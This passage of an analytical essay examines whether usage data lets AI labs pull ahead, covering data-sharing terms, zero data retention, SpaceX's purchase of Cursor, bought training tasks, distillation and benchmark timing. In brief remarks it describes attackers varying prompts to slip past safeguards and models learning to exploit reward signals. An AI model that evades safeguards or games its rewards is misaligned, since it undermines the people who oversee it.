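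The terms also limit which parts of a session a lab may use. Anthropic can train on a whole conversation and on data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic excludes incognito chats and the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. If Claude acts as a personal agent and reads someone's connected inbox to sort out a billing problem, Anthropic may train on the conversation but not on the raw emails, unless the user pastes them into the chat.

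Codex has a separate control for training on "full environments", and changing the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. OpenAI doesn't define the term on the page describing the control, but it presumably covers the files and tools around a task as well as the conversation. A lab would need those files and tools to turn the task into an RL environment, so this may be one of the most valuable permissions for coding, though few people notice the setting.

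Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session from 1 to 3, which is one of the simplest feedback signals. Under its *Data policies*, Anthropic records only the number and can't use it for training. Any reward for training has to come from the sessions themselves or from feedback that users choose to send.

GitHub made a similar change for its coding assistant, Copilot, on April 24, 2026. It now trains on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. It may collect the suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, the structure of the repository and how users move between files. Together these give a nearly complete record of how a programmer responded to the model. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

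GitHub shares this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers, so other labs won't get it. When people use a lab's model through another company's product, the lab may therefore earn revenue without getting data to train on.

GitHub also excludes repositories owned by enterprises from training, even when the programmer has a personal plan. Anthropic's rule depends on the type of account, so a programmer who uses a personal Max subscription for professional work can allow Anthropic to train on that work. Freelancers, founders of small companies and employees who pay for their own tools may supply much of the professional data that Anthropic can use.

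### What businesses agree to

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business or API data by default, but organisations can opt in. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the programme covers only Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud can't take part. A single administrator's decision applies to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic can keep the sessions for up to two years. OpenAI lets organisations choose, for each project, whether to share feedback, evaluation data or API traffic.

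Contracts that restrict training on customer data can remove most of the advantage a lab gets from having more professional activity. Suppose a lab has three times as much of this activity as its rival, but can train on only 20% of it, while the rival can train on 50% of its own. The lab then has only 1.2 times as much usable data. With the middle values from the earlier estimate in months, its lead falls from about eight days to about one. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that Anthropic can train on a smaller share of its activity than its rivals can, since most of its revenue comes from API and model sales, according to 虎嗅网.

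### The dispute over zero data retention

Ordinary business terms let a provider store data for a while but not train on it without permission. Law firms, banks and hospitals often insist on zero data retention instead.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is for security, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can read one if, for example, an automated system flags it.

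Customers reacted badly. *为什么国内AI公司签不了“零数据留存协议”？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reported within days that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable. An adviser quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

OpenAI saw a chance to win over some of these customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, committed to keeping zero data retention available and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, customers store the content on infrastructure they control, automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of risk. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

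Anthropic announced something similar in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets companies keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and receive the alerts themselves. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in November this arrangement covered only customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

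OpenAI also limits its commitment by reserving the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention. Palantir, which supplies software to governments and large companies, has asked Anthropic for a guarantee that can't be revoked.

Neither side gets more business data to train on from its approach. Anthropic's contracts barred it from training on the stored logs without permission, even during the 30 days. The dispute affects the flywheel mainly because worried customers keep some work away from a lab or move it to a rival.

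Chinese providers, too, can store data without training on it. Chinese law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, so they can't offer zero data retention. But 虎嗅网 notes that Alibaba Cloud promises not to train on its customers' data.

### Whether the labs learn from customers anyway

In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies that they "pay for intelligence twice", first in money and then in the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful. Alex Karp of Palantir gave a similar warning. Anthropic replied in its September announcement that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". OpenAI also says it doesn't train on enterprise data unless customers opt in.

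Nadella and Karp both have commercial interests here. Microsoft has been pitching its own AI products to OpenAI's business customers, according to *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Nothing on record contradicts the labs' denials about training on customers' content.

Chavez (2026), who co-founded a privacy-software firm, accepts in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore* that OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data, but argues that the company still learns from it. Chavez notes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its services. OpenAI has published a study that sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title. Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each of its reports on how people use AI.

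Chavez's main example is the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians had a key result by August, after months of work with tools that included Codex. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough, put about 10,000 agents on the problem and announced a solution on September 8, a day after one of the mathematicians posted their results. The company first said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later, it said an internal review had found that prompts from one of the pair, Tristan Buckmaster, could not have influenced the system.

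李 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one it used on Navier–Stokes. That is compatible with the review's finding, because metadata need not include anyone's prompts. But companies worry that records of how their employees use the software could reveal a lot even without names.

Such data could realistically help the flywheel by showing a lab what to work on. A lab could learn from aggregated records that bank analysts spend hours reconciling two sets of accounts, then buy or build practice tasks of that kind. The records wouldn't show how a good analyst resolves a discrepancy, which is what the model needs to learn.

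### The work that companies hold back

The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that the labs need more data from companies in fields such as finance, biotech and energy to build superhuman AI in those fields, and that many of the companies are wary of providing it. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that some large firms had cut their use of the labs' models or demanded new guarantees.

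Few of them have left altogether. Most sort their work by sensitivity, and 李 gives several examples. Nvidia uses Fable for work such as open-source software but uses its own models to monitor its supply chain. The drug maker Novo Nordisk lets employees give Claude public and general material but not proprietary data. A large American utility dropped a plan to test Fable on core power infrastructure, though it still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, bars Fable from work on its proprietary cybersecurity software.

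Companies hold back most of the tasks on which near-exclusive data could put a lab months ahead, so the data that reaches labs is less valuable. Seeing more open-source code and published papers adds little, because they are already available to every developer. Contracts also bar labs from training on most of the business work they do receive.

All the labs face this barrier, which limits the lead any one of them can gain from usage data. A lab that persuaded a few banks or drug makers to share their sessions might gain more than it would from millions of ordinary users. But Anthropic's opt-in programme excludes accounts with zero data retention, so a bank with that protection would have to give it up to take part.

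## How rivals make up for missing usage data

A lab with few users can instead buy a product that already has users, pay experts to write tasks, build simulated workplaces, generate data with its own models, train on a rival's outputs, or hire people who know how the rival works. If these substitutes are good and fairly cheap, even a large lead in usage data won't be worth much.

### What SpaceX got for $60 billion

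Buying a product is the only one of these routes that brings in real usage data, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the main example. Cursor and SpaceXAI announced a partnership in April 2026. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June, and *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes the purchase as a $60 billion all-stock deal. SpaceX completed it on August 14.

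SpaceX gained Cursor's coding records, access to the programmers who add to them every day, and a team that knew how to train models on them. Cursor gained computing power, and said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train AI models.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit carefully selected user data with letting companies like Cursor train competitive models without a big lab's resources. But Cursor did not rely on user data alone, because it trained Composer from Kimi K2.5, a model that China's Moonshot had already pretrained.

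The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8, about three months after the partnership began. The table shows how Grok models did on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Release date (2026) | Model | Score at the time | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Grok 4.3, before the joint models | 53 | — |
| July 8 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 6 |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | 2 |
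| September 21 | Grok 4.7 | — | At least 8, in late October |

Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 by 18 points in ten weeks, based on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) used in August. That version put Grok 4.6 five points above Grok 4.5 and 23 above Grok 4.3. The scores that show a gain of only one point come from two different versions of the index.

That very large jump is roughly what believers in the flywheel should have hoped for, but several other things changed at the same time. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), three times as many as Grok 4.3, according to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌* (2026). 樊's *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters in use times the amount of training text.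 If the parameters in use also tripled, training on the same text would take three times as much computing, and training on three times as much text would take nine times as much.

xAI had also reached the top before without Cursor's records. In July 2025, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Grok 4 had first place on the Artificial Analysis index. So part of the jump in 2026 may just be a capable lab recovering from a bad year.

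Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.5 level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5 on a separate index of coding agents, a better showing than on the general index. Training on Cursor's records should produce that pattern. However, Grok 4.5 also got the top score on a test of customer service at a bank, and it's hard to see how records of people writing software would teach that. This looks more like a model that is stronger overall, with perhaps some extra skill at coding.

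The accounts of the later models don't separate the causes either. DataNorth's *xAI releases Grok 4.6* says Grok 4.6 was trained partly on "high-quality engineering data", which may or may not refer to Cursor's records. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes Grok 4.7's improvement to a larger base model and a longer RL run on harder problems, many of which take hours to complete. Grok 4.7's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 20.3% to 38.0%.

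On CursorBench, the test closest to Cursor's own usage, the improvement was smaller, from 40.4% to 46.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%, so SpaceXAI trailed a rival on this test even though SpaceXAI owned Cursor and had access to its records.

Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive in three to four weeks, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It took more than five weeks, and in SpaceXAI's own comparison it beat Fable 5.1, a newer model than the ones Musk was talking about, on three of seven tests. Musk was less optimistic in private, telling Cursor's staff on the day the purchase closed that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

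By November, Musk had told SpaceX employees much the same thing. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company now earns more from renting out its computing power than from Grok. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it receives all the capacity it ordered, and Google pays roughly $800 million. Grok therefore trains on only part of SpaceX's computing power, while another part goes to Anthropic, the lab SpaceX most needs to catch.

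The purchase shows that a lab with plenty of computing power and newly acquired usage data can get close to the frontier within a few months, but not that the data was necessary. It is also some evidence that data and computing power aren't enough to stay there, since SpaceX had both and slipped back within about ten weeks.

A buyer also has to keep the users, because old sessions lose value quickly. If Cursor's programmers move to Claude Code or Codex, SpaceX will be left with a large archive of how people worked with older, weaker models.

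### Paying experts and vendors for tasks

Paying people to write down what users would have shown is much cheaper. The lab names a skill, and a vendor such as Surge, Mercor or Handshake recruits lawyers, doctors or bankers who have it. These professionals design tasks, write solutions and specify how to score an attempt, either with a strict check or with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. According to Kourabi and Patel, contracts typically last at least three months.

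Data vendors' revenues are the best public guide to how much labs spend on data. Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year as of January 2026. With the smaller vendors and the labs' own data teams, total spending is probably a few billion dollars a year. Even so, Surge's annual revenue is only about a third of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX for computing each month.

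If experts charge $200 an hour and a good task takes 20 hours to write and check, a lab can buy about 250,000 tasks for $1 billion. A popular coding agent might produce more usable sessions than that in a day. But each purchased task comes with a way of scoring it, and a model can attempt it hundreds of times.

The labs buy in different ways:

- **OpenAI** spends the most on data, in Kourabi and Patel's estimate, because it is trying to improve many products at once. It buys from fairly few vendors and is building its own team to avoid paying their margins.
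- **Anthropic** works with more than a dozen companies that make RL environments and is often a new company's first customer. Having many suppliers should push prices down. Coding is still its priority, but it has been buying more for computer use and biology.
- **Google** leaves much of the buying to individual research teams, which mostly want coding and computer-use tasks.

Vendors also spread tasks between labs. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and that purchased environments account for a large part of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A lab can do little to prevent this except demand exclusive contracts, which many vendors sign. It can, however, keep rivals from learning which data it wants most. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several labs largely stopped using Scale for this reason.

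Experts can only write the tasks they think of. A banker who is asked for a realistic spreadsheet problem will probably write a clear one and attach the right files. Real users forget the files, change their minds and ask for something slightly different from what they need. Experts also can't tell a lab how common each kind of request is.

### Building simulated environments

Some vendors build the software a model practises on as well as the tasks. To teach a model to order food, for example, they copy a delivery site. Kourabi and Patel report a typical price of about $20,000 per site and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, three hundred would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for every later model.

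Coding environments are in the most demand, and labs can make them almost automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe the process behind SWE-rebench, a public set of such tasks:

1. Software collects changes that programmers have made to public projects on GitHub. SWE-rebench started with 450,000.
2. It keeps the changes that fix a clearly described problem and come with tests.
3. A language model works out how to install each project.
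4. The software runs the tests before and after the change. At least one must fail before and pass after, and none that passed before may break.

Only 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the original changes. That is still enough to be useful, since DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A lab can create more tasks by deliberately breaking working code, for instance by removing a loop, and asking the model to repair it.

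Anyone can turn public code into training environments, so private code is worth more. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying failed startups specifically for their code, which they can use in the same way.

The filtering in step 2 is also the method's weakness. It removes vaguely described problems because a program can't easily turn them into tasks, but people bring many such problems to coding agents. A lab can shorten the remaining descriptions or make them vaguer, but it then has to guess what a confused user would have left out.

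### Generating data with models

A lab can also have its current model write problems and solutions, then train the next model on the good ones. This is one of the faster routes, since it needs computing time but no contracts or customers. For instance, Grok 4.5 regenerated worked examples for Grok 4.6. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceXAI focused that stage on science and programming.

The method works well when the model can sometimes do the task and a reliable check can pick out the successes. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, eight attempts give it a 94% chance of at least one correct solution to learn from (1 − 0.7⁸). If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 8%, and the lab has to run many more attempts.

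Mistakes in the check do more damage on hard problems. If the check accepts every correct solution and also 10% of the wrong ones, 81% of the accepted solutions to the easier problem are correct. For the harder problem, only 9% are, so the lab would be training its model mostly on wrong solutions. Computer programs and mathematical proofs have good checks, but legal advice doesn't, and generating more advice doesn't fix that. User feedback is most valuable for this kind of work, although users are often poor judges of it too.

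### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab that is behind sends many requests to a competitor's model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

This matters for the flywheel because it gives a rival the benefits of usage data without the data. If Claude handles vague bug reports well because Anthropic trained on thousands of them, a rival can write some vague bug reports, send them to Claude and learn from the replies. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $50,000. Long agent sessions also use a lot of input tokens, so the real bill could be several times higher, but still tiny compared with $60 billion.

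In 2026, American labs accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale without permission. Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation matters as much as the accusations suggest. One reason for doubt is that training on a better model's outputs gives a model examples of how to do the job well but little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so it still needs RL, along with the tasks and computing power that RL requires. Another is that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, according to Artificial Analysis, and a model that mostly imitated others would be unlikely to beat them all.

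Distillation also can't start until the leading lab releases its model. If that lab trains on its users' records in March and releases the model in June, a follower that relies on copying starts three months late and then needs time for its own training. The leader stays several months ahead even if the copying is perfect.

### Hiring

Labs can hire people who have already solved the problem elsewhere. An engineer who helped design a reward based on users' edits probably knows which signals were useful and which the model learned to exploit. That could save a new employer months of failed experiments. But the engineer has to leave the previous employer's data behind, so hiring helps most when the new lab has data of its own.

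Google owns Docs and Sheets, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel thought in January that it was mostly a matter of time and internal politics before Google trained Gemini on this behaviour. Google can hire researchers fairly quickly if it spends enough, but money may not persuade the team that runs Sheets to share its data.

SpaceX got Cursor's researchers as part of the purchase. Their skill at training models may be another explanation for Grok 4.5's improvement, one that has little to do with the usage records.

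### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models rely heavily on these substitutes, so their lag gives some idea of how well the substitutes work. They have some users of their own, but when another company runs a downloaded model, the developer normally doesn't see the sessions. They can miss a lot of traffic this way. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

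Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It considered the open model to have matched the closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled fits.

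That rule favors the open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, which beat GPT-5 from the previous August but not Gemini 3 Pro from November. By that stricter measure, it was at least five months behind.

Either figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the lead that a large product's usage data provides. Open-weight developers also have less computing power and less money, which must explain some of the lag. If those disadvantages explain half of it, usage data can account for at most two or three months, and less if the closed labs have other advantages. OpenAI and Google are much better equipped than Moonshot, so a gap in usage data should set them back by less.

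The limit isn't strict, because the lag compares only released models. Closed labs sometimes hold back their best models, and safety testing delays others. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable.

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's four-month estimate is slightly higher than its earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues find that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

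Epoch AI tracks a moving frontier, while Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match one fixed model, and their answer depends a good deal on which model they choose. A strong flywheel should have made catching up noticeably slower once coding agents became popular, but neither result shows that, since catching up took at most one month longer.

Cloutier and colleagues give a reason to distrust their own numbers. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's products are better and partly because developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

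### Does the jump from 3 points to 12 support the flywheel?

In October the Artificial Analysis index switched to mostly private tests, which widened the gap between open and closed models from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure understates the gap because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, although its weights had not yet been released. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the leader and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

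Someone who believes in the flywheel could argue that the public benchmarks understated its effects because open-weight developers had trained for them, while the private tests measured the skills that come from real use. If so, the gap should be widest in coding, where closed labs have the most informative usage data, and narrower on exam questions and physics, where user feedback should help less.

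| Test | Subject | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 46% | 28% | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | Below 67% | 67% | Open model ahead |

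The order of the gaps is almost the reverse of what the flywheel predicts. The gap is widest on exam questions and smallest on one of the two coding tests, and an open-weight model wins the other coding test. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but comparing the odds of success gives the same order.

Grok 4.6, a closed model from a company with access to Cursor's records, provides a second check. In August it was two points behind the leader and slightly ahead of Kimi K3. By December, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gave the same model a score of 31, one point below the best downloadable models' score in October. It scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 17% on version 4.0, so usage data evidently didn't prevent it from scoring much lower on the new tests.

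The jump is good evidence that the old index understated the closed labs' overall lead, but very weak evidence that usage data produced that lead. The results by subject are slight evidence against that explanation.

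## How release dates created and hid leads in 2026

Release dates, like new tests, can change the gap between two labs overnight. The leading labs release a new top model every two or three months but rarely in the same week, so one lab's best model is usually newer than its rival's. The lab with the newest model tends to rank first, even if it isn't improving faster than the others.

### Two equal labs that take turns in front

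Suppose labs A and B both improve at 2 points a month. Each releases a model every three months, and B's releases come six weeks after A's. When A releases a model that scores 100, B's best model is six weeks old and scores 97. Six weeks later, B releases one that scores 103. The labs take turns leading by 3 points for six weeks at a time, although neither is really ahead.

Now suppose B finishes the 103 model on time but holds it back for two months of safety testing.

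| Month | Both labs on time | B's model two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 100, B 97: A leads by 3 | A 100, B 97: A leads by 3 |
| 1.5 | A 100, B 103: B leads by 3 | A 100, B 97: A leads by 3 |
| 3 | A 106, B 103: A leads by 3 | A 106, B 97: A leads by 9 |
| 3.5 | A 106, B 103: A leads by 3 | A 106, B 103: A leads by 3 |
| 4.5 | A 106, B 109: B leads by 3 | A 106, B 109: B leads by 3 |

The delay keeps A in first place for four and a half months. For two weeks A is 9 points ahead, which looks like four and a half months of progress. If B had spent the two months improving the model, it would have scored 107 on release and taken first place.

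To pass the test for a substantial lead, A must stay at least three months of progress (6 points here) ahead for 90 days. A two-month delay isn't enough for that, but a delay of four and a half months would be. A would then stay 9 points ahead from month 3 to month 6, even though its models would be no better than B's after accounting for release dates.

One correction is to compare models as if they were the same age:

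adjusted gap = (A's score − B's score) − pace × (months by which A's model is newer)

In the example, A's 3-point lead becomes 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. A delayed model still distorts the comparison, because its release date makes it look newer than it is. Going by release dates, B's late model seems 4 points worse than A's. Using the date B finished training would correct this, but labs rarely publish it.

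Another correction is to fit a straight line to each lab's releases and compare the lines' values on the same date. This requires several releases per lab, but one unusual release date distorts the comparison less.

### The year on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis used at least seven versions of its index in 2026, so rows in the table below are comparable only if they have the same version number. The gap is the leader's margin over the best model from any other lab.

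| Date | Version | New model and score | Leader afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | None (first scores on this version) | OpenAI (GPT-5.2, 50) | 1 |
| February 19 | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | Google | 4 |
| April 23 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | OpenAI | 3 |
| May 28 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 | Anthropic | 1 |
| July 9 | 4.1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 | Anthropic (Fable 5, 62) | 1 |
| July 24 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Anthropic | 2 |
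| About September 1 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | Anthropic | 5 |
| September 3 | 4.1.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 61 | Anthropic | 5 over OpenAI |
| September 9 | Later version | None (same models, both 53) | Anthropic and OpenAI | 0 |
| October 27 | 5 | None (first scores on this version) | Anthropic (Opus 5.5, 58) | 1 |
| October 28 | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | Google | 1 |
| November 9 | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Anthropic | 5 |
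| November 17 | 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Anthropic | 3 |

The first five months look much like the two-lab example with a third lab added. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* described January as a three-way tie. In February Google went 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which nearly eliminated Google's lead. A copy of the June scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Gemini at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8. OpenAI took a 3-point lead with GPT-5.5 and held it for five weeks.

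Anthropic was in first place from late May until early September, and on version 4.1.1 its margin grew from 1 point to 2 and then to 5. The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next top model, didn't reduce that margin. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that the model appeared to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2* listed it at 61, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to the widening lead that a flywheel should produce.

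Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared when the tests changed. On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index, which dropped a science test that had become too easy, added two tests of office work and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. The company said it had put off changes to keep the index stable through the big launches. On September 9, after a further revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two models were tied at 53. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol had risen from zero to 4 points and then to 6 in under a week. Fable 5.1 and Astra came out within days of each other, so their ages can't explain the lead or its disappearance. Either the old tests underrated Astra or the new ones happened to suit it, and in both cases the lead is weak evidence that Anthropic was moving further ahead of its rivals.

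Google is the best example of a delay. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it was still in testing in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google's best available model, the small and cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" In late October, Google's best model was 8 points behind the leader, and a day later Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place.

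Google's rank in September was a poor guide to its rank in October, because the September gap mostly reflected how long ago Google had last released a large model. FutureSearch had warned against judging Google by such a gap, pointing out that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both entered the same index in first place. The wait for a large model still hurt Google, since its customers had to use smaller ones for most of the year.

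Only selected users had access to Carbon when it took first place. If limited access doesn't count as a release, Anthropic led without a break from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2.

Release dates matter least in November, when all three labs released models within nine days. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later and scored 3 points lower, judging by Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out a day after that and was only a small improvement on Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The newer models scored lower, so correcting for age slightly widens Anthropic's lead.

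OpenAI's top model gained 5 points on version 5 between early September and mid-November, or about 2 points a month. At that pace, Anthropic's 3-point lead amounts to about a month and a half. The best score from any lab rose faster, from 57 to 65 in about ten weeks, which would make the lead less than a month.

By December 6 none of the three had released a newer top model.

Other tests put a different model first even in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The paper also found the model poor at software engineering, and Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents.

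### The year on the Epoch index

Epoch AI's scale allows comparisons across the whole year, although scores shift slightly each time the company refits it. The last column below compares each model's score with the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models since September 2024, so it measures how good a model was for its release date.

| Date | New model | ECI | Leader afterwards | Gap | Distance from trend |
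|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | OpenAI | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | OpenAI | 3.6 | +0.3 |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | OpenAI | 2.6 | −3.9 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | OpenAI | 5.8 | +1.6 |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | OpenAI | 4.0 | −3.8 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Anthropic | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | Anthropic | 0.8 | −2.1 |
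| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | Anthropic | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | OpenAI | 2 | +0.7 |

Anthropic's lead in June was news because it was the company's first since 2024, as ProPakistani noted. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but GPT-5.5 Pro had come out seven weeks earlier. The trend rises 14 points a year, or about 1.8 points in seven weeks, so when each model is compared with the trend on its own release date, Fable 5 is 1.0 point behind.

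That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because it uses only OpenAI's earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month after Fable 5 and scored 1.4 points less, so Fable 5 leads it by 2.6 points after correcting for age. The two adjusted gaps average 0.8 points in Anthropic's favour. The choice of pace affects this average less because a faster pace counts against Fable 5 in one comparison and for it in the other. At 24 points a year, the average is 0.5 points.

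Lines fitted to each lab's scores show that Anthropic gained 3 or 4 points on OpenAI between late November and late July, a gradual change that the rankings hide. The line through OpenAI's best model from each of its five main releases between December and July rises by about 12 points a year. The line through Anthropic's six releases between November and July rises by about 18. OpenAI's line is 4.5 points higher in late November but less than a point higher in late July. Part of the narrowing occurs because Epoch AI scored OpenAI's Pro versions for most of these releases but not for GPT-5.6. If only the standard versions are counted, OpenAI goes from 2.7 points ahead to 0.3 behind.

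Those were the months after companies had moved to Claude Code in large numbers, so a believer in the flywheel would have predicted roughly this catch-up. However, each line is based on only five or six models, with wide error bars. Extended to early September, the two lines meet at 164. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scored exactly that, while GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Lee also found that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software-engineering index. The two models were released at almost the same time, so release dates can't explain that lead in coding.

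In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Withheld, suspended and shelved models

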